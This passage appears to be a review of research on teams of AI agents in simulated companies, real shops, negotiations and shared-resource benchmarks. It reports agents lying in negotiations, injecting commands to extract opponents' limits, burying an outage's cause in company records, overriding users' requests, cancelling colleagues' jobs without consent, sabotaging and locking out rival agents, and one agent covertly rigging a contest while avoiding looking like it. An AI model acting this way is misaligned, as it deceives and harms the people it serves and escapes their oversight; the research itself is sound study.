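Most of these failures would be familiar to any manager. Requirements get lost between the person who talks to the customer and the person who does the work, and reviewers approve work they have barely read. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't solve this, because badly structured organisations can fail even when their people are capable. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that better models help quite a lot, though their puzzles involved only two agents.

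Other failures seem less human. An employee told several times that a problem lacked the necessary numbers would probably not keep replying "continue". People also tend to ask when they don't know something, but in one run that Cemri and colleagues recorded, agents that needed an access token for a music service used a password instead, without asking whether that was right.

How well agents refuse is harder to judge. The agent with the ribbon problem did refuse, but its partner had no instruction to accept that answer. Cemri and colleagues later added a prompt rule letting agents report a problem as unsolvable. The false approvals in *TeamBench* suggest that agents are too reluctant to reject a colleague's work, but the human checkers had the same weakness.

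Agents also usually forget who made a mistake. The listener in Anthropic's scout test learned to ignore an unreliable scout, but only within a single session. In a company, people remember for years whose figures to double-check. A harness could keep a record of which agents made mistakes, and *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking where each claim came from. But if the agents are copies of one model, replacing the one that erred may not help much, because the next copy could easily make the same mistake.

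## Simulated companies and shared software projects

Most of the tests described so far end when a team hands in an answer, but a company has to keep going. Its departments change each other's records, and its goals, such as profit and safety, sometimes conflict. To study how agents handle these conditions, researchers build simulated companies where agents have jobs such as finance or engineering, communicate by email or a ticketing system, and work on shared files and records.

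### What a simulated company can show

Researchers can study a simulated company in ways that aren't all possible with a real firm. They can run the same company dozens of times and change only one thing, such as the model or the number of agents. They can also read every message, and give the whole job to a single agent to see what difference the team made.

Most simulated companies have no courts and no customers who can take their business elsewhere. The simulations rarely run long enough for an agent to need to remember a decision from two years ago. An agent that helps plan an illegal scheme gets a low ethics score, but it can't lose its savings or go to prison as a human employee could.

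The results also depend on the rules the designer chooses. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested the same simulated buyers and sellers under five sets of trading rules. When the agents bargained in pairs, prices came close to the competitive level, but many trades that would have benefited both sides never happened. Someone who tested only those rules might have concluded that agents are bad at trading.

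*TheAgentCompany*, from December 2024, was an early and influential simulated company. An agent works at a small software firm, browsing internal websites, writing code, running programs and messaging its colleagues. The benchmark mostly tests one agent among simulated colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how well a team of agents coordinates. In the version published in 2025, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself.

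That score is probably far below what current agents could achieve. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reports newer results on WorkBench, the set of office tasks that Kim and colleagues also used. In March 2024, the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and accidentally did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% and did accidental harm on 2.5%.

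### A consultancy and a software team

Individual agents have become better at office work and do less damage, but a team of them may still behave badly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which the most profitable choice was often unethical. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, as well as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. Every agent in a team worked towards the same goal.

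In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal for the client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a US federal agency's action against wrongdoing. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans, and another was a company planning layoffs. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal.

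The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who had to approve each other's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, in a dataset where false articles were more popular on average. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

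Seven language models from different providers scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. The business scale covered whether the proposal addressed the client's problem, had original ideas, gave specific steps, saved money, worked quickly and created value. The ethics scale had eight questions on matters such as discrimination, privacy and personal safety, adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers measured the software without judges, by running each program and counting the views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

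With Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 2.92 points out of a possible 6.

The loan task gives an example of such a gap. The bank had noticed that it earned 3.2 times as much per dollar lent from some groups of customers, often poorer households and certain minorities, because they extended their loans, refinanced them or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested clearer fees and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed using zip codes to find households that earned less than $45,000, designing loans that would lead them to refinance, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

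Single agents refused more often than teams did, and proposals that contained a refusal scored 6.86 for ethics on average. Excluding refusals shrinks the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams by about 22%, to 2.27 points. Single agents that did what the client asked still averaged 5.75. On the task of growing a social media company, they scored 6.53 and teams scored 3.41.

The business scores are harder to interpret. The judges had to check whether a proposal had switched to a different or more ethical problem, so an agent that refused the job lost business points for the same decision that raised its ethics score. Part of the team's lead in business scores therefore comes from its willingness to do the job, not from better coordination.

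Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters had to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the human ratings, but it remained when the researchers removed the refusals. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were chosen for expertise in ethics.

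### How a team loses its scruples

When an agent working alone refuses, the project stops, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to colleagues who were still taking part. The communications director then received material mostly from the agents that had complied with the request. In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues describe agents ignoring emails about ethical concerns or leaving the sender out of later conversations.

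Dividing the work also narrowed what each agent considered. An agent that had to project a bank's revenue could do so without asking where the revenue came from. Others noticed the problem with a plan but, trying to help their colleagues, added warnings or compliance paperwork instead of rejecting it. In the loan proposal, the documents meant to satisfy regulators grew out of ethical concerns that some agents had raised.

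In one run of the news task, a single agent lowered the rank of articles that were likely to be false. Its top 50 contained 20% misinformation and drew 2.7 million views, compared with 88% and 4.1 million for the team's top 50. Both exceeded the task's 5% limit on misinformation. On the team, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote a formula that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false.

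That formula didn't include expected views. The team probably got more views only because false articles were more popular in this dataset, so the result looks more like a mistake than a decision to put revenue first. A programmer who misread "misinformation score" as something to maximise could have made the same mistake. The check between colleagues failed, as it often did in *TeamBench*.

### Which teams had the problem

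Shen and colleagues varied the structure of the consultancy by sampling 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy, some with a central hub and some with neither. These differences had little effect on the gap. The number of agents with prompts telling them to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding even a few such agents to an otherwise well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business.

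The effect of using a team instead of a single agent depended heavily on the language model. The table shows the change in score, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
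| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | not significantly different from −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released only three months after Opus 4.1, the ethics gap between agents working alone and in a team almost closed on the sepsis task and, on average, in the consultancy. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training helped, especially because Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 on tasks involving email. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap stayed about the same.

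With Opus 4.5, the consultancy team's business advantage over a single agent almost disappeared as well. This is at least as much of a problem as the ethics result for anyone who expects AI firms to outperform because of how they are organised.

Results for other models were mixed. Sonnet 4 teams also scored lower on ethics than single agents, most clearly when the agents were prompted to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, so its teams had little room to do worse. GPT-5 mini teams often did worse on business than a single agent because their agents failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly.

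Shen and colleagues report that having agents review each other's work did not close the gap. They leave other remedies, such as a monitor that watches the whole team or rules that apply to every member, to future work. They conclude that a model can follow its developer's rules when it works alone and break them when it works in a team, so companies need to test the team as well. They don't claim that every model has this problem or that their scale captures everything ethics involves.

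### When the records drift from the facts

In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Rohit Krishnan looked for a similar problem in the records of a simulated repair company, Helios Field Services. Five agents were in charge of its operations, finance, customer success, engineering and compliance. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, had an outage. If the outage lasted past a certain limit, Helios had to open a review and give Clearwater credit.

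The agents learned about the outage gradually. The finance agent wrote that the problem involved "release timing" but left out the decision that had caused the outage, which was to hold an approval. The engineering agent read this and wrote an account that didn't mention the hold. The operations agent then updated the work order based on engineering's account. By the sixth round, the company's records all gave the same account of the outage, which omitted its cause.

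All five agents had received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they kept to their earlier accounts and wrote five more reports based on them. The clock ended up stopped in the billing system, although the outage had lasted long enough for the customer to get credit. Krishnan points out that people would call this misconduct if a human manager had done it after writing the same notes. He also sees several failures from MAST, such as agents acting against their own reasoning.

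A single agent that went through the same events did not drift. But Krishnan doesn't report how many runs he did, and he tried several scenarios before finding one in which the team went wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such drift can happen, but not how often.

Agents stayed honest in scenarios where the test looked like an invitation to cover something up, where the serious evidence was visible early, or where their prompts told them to revise outdated explanations. The problem also tended to disappear when every agent could read and edit the same document. A firm that wants to avoid drift could start with a shared document, though it would become harder to use as the firm grew because every agent would have to read more of it. Krishnan suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the company's records consistent.

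### Eighty agents and one game

A large software project tests a team differently because agents' contributions that look fine separately also have to work together. In August 2026, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the team shared a forum and a code repository.

An agent that wanted to add its work to the main version of the game had to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes. If two agents changed the same lines in different ways, their requests conflicted and somebody had to sort it out. Anthropic measured the share of requests that the team merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, or how much an agent worked on files that others had written too. If *w* is the share of a file that an agent wrote, then

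code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

where the sums run over all files. Suppose an agent wrote the whole of one file and half of another. Its score is (0 + 0.25) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.17. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9.

Teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often changed the same files, then abandoned their work when it conflicted. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests to merge changes, respectively, and left most of them unfinished. The share they merged fell steeply as the teams grew.

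Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their work, largely because their agents avoided working in the same files. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 teams both shared code and merged most of it, and their level of sharing was high only compared with the other teams. Sonnet 5 was the most recent model Anthropic tested, so this may be early evidence that newer models are getting better at working together.

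Keeping to separate files can still be good teamwork. Human software companies often give each team its own part of a program so that people don't have to negotiate every change, though somebody still has to make the parts fit. A high merge rate shows that the agents resolved or avoided conflicts, but it doesn't measure the quality of the game.

The games were all bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames poor taste in game design and says that models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work. Anthropic didn't compare the games with one made by a single agent, so it is unclear whether the teams made them worse.

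Anthropic also varied how it organised the teams. In one prompt, it only told agents to form teams and cooperate. In another, it specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent. None of this made much difference, evidently because assigning an agent a role doesn't give it the skill to do the job. Choosing a better model did far more for the merge rate.

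### A town where the money stops moving

A company also has to respond to changes in the economy around it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and could talk to each other. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and covered two simulated weeks.

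In simulation runs where 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. The whole increase came from two changes: about 1.50 times as many businesses made sales, and each of those took in 3.07 times as much.

Almost none of this money reached the workers. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus, whether business was slow or booming.

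The agents also kept most of the money they received directly. In another set of runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, these agents still had 96.7% of it. Studies of human households usually find that people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though those studies tend to last months.

The results on wages and prices are less strange than they look, because the runs were short. A real café might not print a new menu or raise its waiters' pay in the first two weeks of a busy season either. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed prices to be partly sticky, and that agents rarely used the tool for changing them. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but haven't tested this.

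Longer runs changed one of the main results. After two weeks, agents' wealth had a correlation of 0.964 with their starting wealth, so agents who started rich generally stayed rich. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks, and it was 0.752 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. Most simulations of this kind stop after a week or two, when agents' relative wealth still appears fixed.

The choice of model also had a large effect. When gpt-oss-20b replaced Qwen, median wealth was 22.9% lower and agents moved between richer and poorer groups more often. Removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference, but six pairs of runs may have been too few to reveal one.

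The town provides limited evidence about how agents negotiate, because the agents barely managed to talk. About 95% to 97% of their conversation invitations failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The agents kept sending invitations even after thousands of clear error messages.

### Shops and cafés with real customers

Trials with real customers avoid some of these problems but are harder to control. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices with help from the startup Andon Labs. Claudius had lost money in an earlier trial. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models (first Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5), better tools, and two other agents to work with. Seymour Cash was its chief executive, and Clothius designed custom merchandise.

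Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from giving too much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business even more than discounts. The two agents also spent hours on some nights congratulating each other on their "eternal transcendence".

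The shops became more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Patel's idea of replacing middle managers with copies of the chief executive could have the same problem, because a manager is most useful when it notices what the worker missed.

Clothius helped more, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Written procedures also helped a lot. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made its promises less generous but more realistic. Because Anthropic changed many things at once, it can't say how much of the profit came from having a team. The agents also needed a great deal of human support, with business decisions as well as stocking the fridge. For example, Claudius and Cash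 were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a lead agent runs each one with helpers for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical work. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think humans could run the vending business much better. But when about 25 journalists tested one of the company's agents with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

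The larger businesses have had poor results. Andon's café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini agent called Mona, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Mona arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements competently, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context.

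Andon hoped that the early losses came mainly from setting up the café, but by November that explanation had become less convincing. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days it spent at least as much on tokens as it earned.

Andon's shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop's manager, an agent called Luna, had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. A human manager might well have dismissed the worker too, but would probably have remembered the policy.

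### What a human firm would add

Nobody ran a human firm alongside these companies, so the experiments can't show whether agents coordinate better or worse than people. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 teams behaved less ethically than a single agent, but the tasks came from cases in which people had allegedly done much the same. The loan task, for example, was based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. Because the researchers chose cases where something had gone wrong, the cases don't show how often a human consultancy would accept such a job, and it might refuse less often than the agents did.

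It is also hard to tell how much of the café's losses came from Mona's bad decisions, and harder still to tell how much came from poor coordination between the lead agent and its helpers. There is no similar café under human management for comparison. Many cafés run by people fail, and a poor location or an unappealing menu could ruin one whoever managed it. Forgetting an old order is a memory failure that a single agent could also have.

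Petersson has proposed something close to the missing comparison. He advises large companies to build a shadow copy of themselves, have agents run it alongside the real business, and see where the copy fails. This would work well for decisions that can be checked afterwards, such as whether a shop ordered the right amount of bread for the day's sales. It would be less useful for prices or hiring, because real customers and employees would never react to the shadow company's decisions. A chain with many similar branches could go further by randomly assigning some to agents and the rest to human managers. It could then compare profits, complaints and broken rules over a year, including the cost of tokens and of every human intervention.

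## Negotiation and conflicts between agents

Agents in charge of a branch would also have to deal with suppliers, landlords and customers, some of whom may soon use agents of their own. The agents on both sides could easily be copies of the same model, but they wouldn't share a goal. The case for an organisational advantage depends on copies sharing one. Negotiations and disputes show how copies behave when instructed to pursue different goals.

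### What makes a good deal

Researchers usually measure how often the two sides agree, how much they gain together and how they divide the gain. A side's gain is what the deal is worth to it minus what it would get by walking away. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, define the main measures like this:

joint gain = buyer's gain + seller's gain

share = one side's gain ÷ joint gain

efficiency = joint gain ÷ largest possible joint gain

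Suppose a café is buying an oven, and only the price and delivery date are left to negotiate. The café needs the oven soon, so getting its preferred date is worth 80 points to it and getting its preferred price is worth 20. For the seller, getting its preferred price is worth 80 points and getting its preferred date is worth 20. Either side would get 20 points by walking away.

| Deal | Café's points | Seller's points | Joint gain | Efficiency |
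|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50% |
| Café chooses the date, seller chooses the price | 80 | 80 | 120 | 100% |

Both deals count as agreements and divide the gain equally, but the second gives each side twice as much. Joint gain is therefore the best measure of coordination, while each side's share only shows who bargained harder. If price were the only issue, the joint gain would be the same at any price the two sides agreed on.

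Agents can reach agreement often and still bargain poorly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. But they took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Once delay had a cost, the agents kept only 66.2% of the gain, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents on price negotiation and warn that deal rates don't reveal why agents fail. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) adds that an agreement doesn't prove that an agent represented its user faithfully. For example, an agent that reveals its user's top price in its first message will probably close many deals.

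### Agents and human negotiators

Few trials include human negotiators, and even fewer compare people bargaining with each other to agents doing the same. Zhu and colleagues did this with 23 pairs of students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. The students negotiated a job offer with several issues and captured an average of 87.4% of the possible joint gain. The researchers then had pairs of agents on the same model negotiate the same job offer 20 times. In one version, the harness made each agent track what the other side seemed to want and plan every round.

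| Pair | Efficiency | Efficiency with planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without planning, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while several models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did significantly worse. With planning, no model did significantly worse. This is some of the best evidence that two agents can coordinate better than two trained people, though skill at arithmetic may explain part of the result, because a negotiator who can't work out what a deal is worth will miss good trades. In other negotiations, GPT-5's calculations were correct 99.6% of the time and GPT-4.1's only 5.4%.

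The students also negotiated against GPT-5. When they sold it a property, with price as the only issue, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain in 68 balanced sessions. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, students who had just received extra coaching took 53.8% of the gain in 40 sessions, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

Some agents also lied often. In negotiations between different models, language model judges put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when agents negotiated over several issues and 50% when they negotiated only over price. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share.

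*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with agents in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both gain when the first player trades it to the second for a green chip.

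With three colours, groups of people captured 59% of the possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro groups captured 42% to 45% across versions of the game, and a program written for the game captured 74% to 80%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other copies accepted. The researchers never mixed people and agents in a group, and GPT-4o might do much worse against players who exploit its generosity. Both language models date from 2024.

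It is also unclear how far lessons from human negotiation apply to agents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that some studies find strong similarities between human and agent negotiation, while others find important differences. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tested agents in nine bargaining settings, including monopoly and deception, and found that the agents' strategies often differed from what people prefer.

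### Copies of one model on opposite sides

In an early test, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 swap resources, split $100 and haggle over a price. They ran 60 negotiations for each pairing and order of play. In the haggling game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. As the buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average, so it took almost all the gain from the trade.

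Bianchi and colleagues also had copies of GPT-4 play each other with different instructions. An agent that pretended to be desperate could raise its payoff by 20%. In the game where agents split $100, an agent that insulted its opponent got the larger share in 82% of the games with a winner. But more games ended without a deal, so its average payoff barely changed.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental and a job. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions.

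Agents told to be warm and friendly reached more deals, and so earned more points in negotiations over several issues, but they got less out of each deal. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but created a smaller joint gain. The agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that tricked opponents into revealing what they would accept. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The best agent overall analysed its position thoroughly before bargaining and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain. Copies of one model can therefore cheat each other or find excellent deals together, depending on their instructions.

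By the time of the report, 259 people had also held 1,550 negotiations with the agents in this competition, and their ratings of the experience broadly agreed with the ratings that agents gave. But Vaccaro and colleagues don't report whether people got better deals than agents did.

Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled without human help. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

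Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 from the same buyer.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who did so. This may be because the employees only answered a short interview, while the competition's entrants had spent days refining their instructions.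 Nobody ran the same market with people haggling for themselves, so it is unclear whether the agents found more good trades than their owners would have.

### A market with too much choice

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted, then negotiate and pay. The customer gained the value of the order minus its price, but a purchase that missed any requirement had no value.

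When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, even though waiting would have let them compare it with others. The fastest business was 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as a slow one. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or cutting its prices.

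### One agent for everyone, or one each

Many conflicts are milder than a negotiation over price, such as when several people make clashing requests for the same calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) tested whether it is better to give each person an agent or to have one agent, the coordinator, serve them all. It reports results for two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-Max. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of the scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

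- In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers want jobs finished overnight, but their shared token budget is too small for all of them.
- In the second, four programmers want their bug fixes in the next release, but the shared test machines can't check every fix in time.
- In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time.
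- In the fourth, 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table compares the coordinator with a team whose agents could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they had moved. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

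| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator met the specific request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that couldn't send messages almost never met it, and they reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best result with the token budget. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81.0%) than with it (69.5%). Teams without messaging could still read and write patients' notes, which may have given them enough information without the distraction of messages.

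The coordinator had the advantages of seeing everyone's requests and working for all of the users. The researchers didn't test a team whose agents had separate information but the same user, so the totals don't show how much competing loyalties reduced performance.

In the clinic task, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%. When one call contained all the facts, the teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. Patients competed for appointments in both versions, so most of the gap between these teams and the coordinator in the first version came from scattered information. Opus 5 teams had a different problem, because they trailed the coordinator by more than 12 points in both versions. In 80% of the cases they failed when the facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the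 end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

### Stalling, overriding and making things up

In larger teams, many agents never did anything. When teams shared a token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also wasted more of the budget on jobs they didn't finish.

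Some agents interfered too much with their colleagues' work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a colleague's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because an agent at least decided which jobs to drop. But researchers would probably not consider it good teamwork if a colleague's agent cancelled their experiment without asking.

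In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode someone's specific request in 65% to 77% of team runs, for example by removing the item they had asked for. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A language model identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's. They also couldn't show that the overrides or the unfounded claims caused the poor results.

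Unread messages seem to have been a bigger problem. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but when it paid, the request was in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Teams kept the request in 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent had it in context, and in 19% to 36% of the others. The problem is partly due to a weakness in the harness, which let an agent pay before it received its messages.

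### Different remedies for different jobs

With the token budget, adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own helped. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator, even though each user still had a separate agent. The teams seem to have lacked an agent responsible for the whole budget. With the test machines, teams reached 97% when the agents knew the order of priority and the lead began by dropping the least important fix, though each scenario had only five runs.

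At the clinic, clearer instructions alone raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The instructions told agents to give urgent patients an appointment that day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator was tested without these instructions, which might have helped it too.

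Letting only a lead pay barely helped with group orders. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 45.5% succeeded, compared with 47.4% when only a lead could pay. Success rose to 73.1% when the researchers instead blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The same rule raised Sonnet 5's success rate on repeated runs from 30.3% to 62.3%.

These results are encouraging for a company that controls the whole system, but it is less clear who would appoint the lead when the agents belong to strangers. The study also did not test human assistants, who can make the same mistake of booking a restaurant before reading their messages.

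### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents can do much worse than get in each other's way. In August 2026, Anthropic gave conflicting instructions to three copies of a model. Each copy had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and each model tested went through 120 runs.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were blocking them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They shut down rival programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software. Anthropic classified a run as settled by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a solution.

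Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent had already won by force before it backed down.

Identical weights didn't prevent the conflict. They may have made it easier to end, but Anthropic didn't report any runs that mixed models, so there is nothing to compare the truces with. The large difference between models suggests that this kind of behaviour can improve quickly.

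In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The contest ended the dispute in an orderly way, but the losing agents accepted the result and gave up on their instructions, so two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

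### When sellers get along too well

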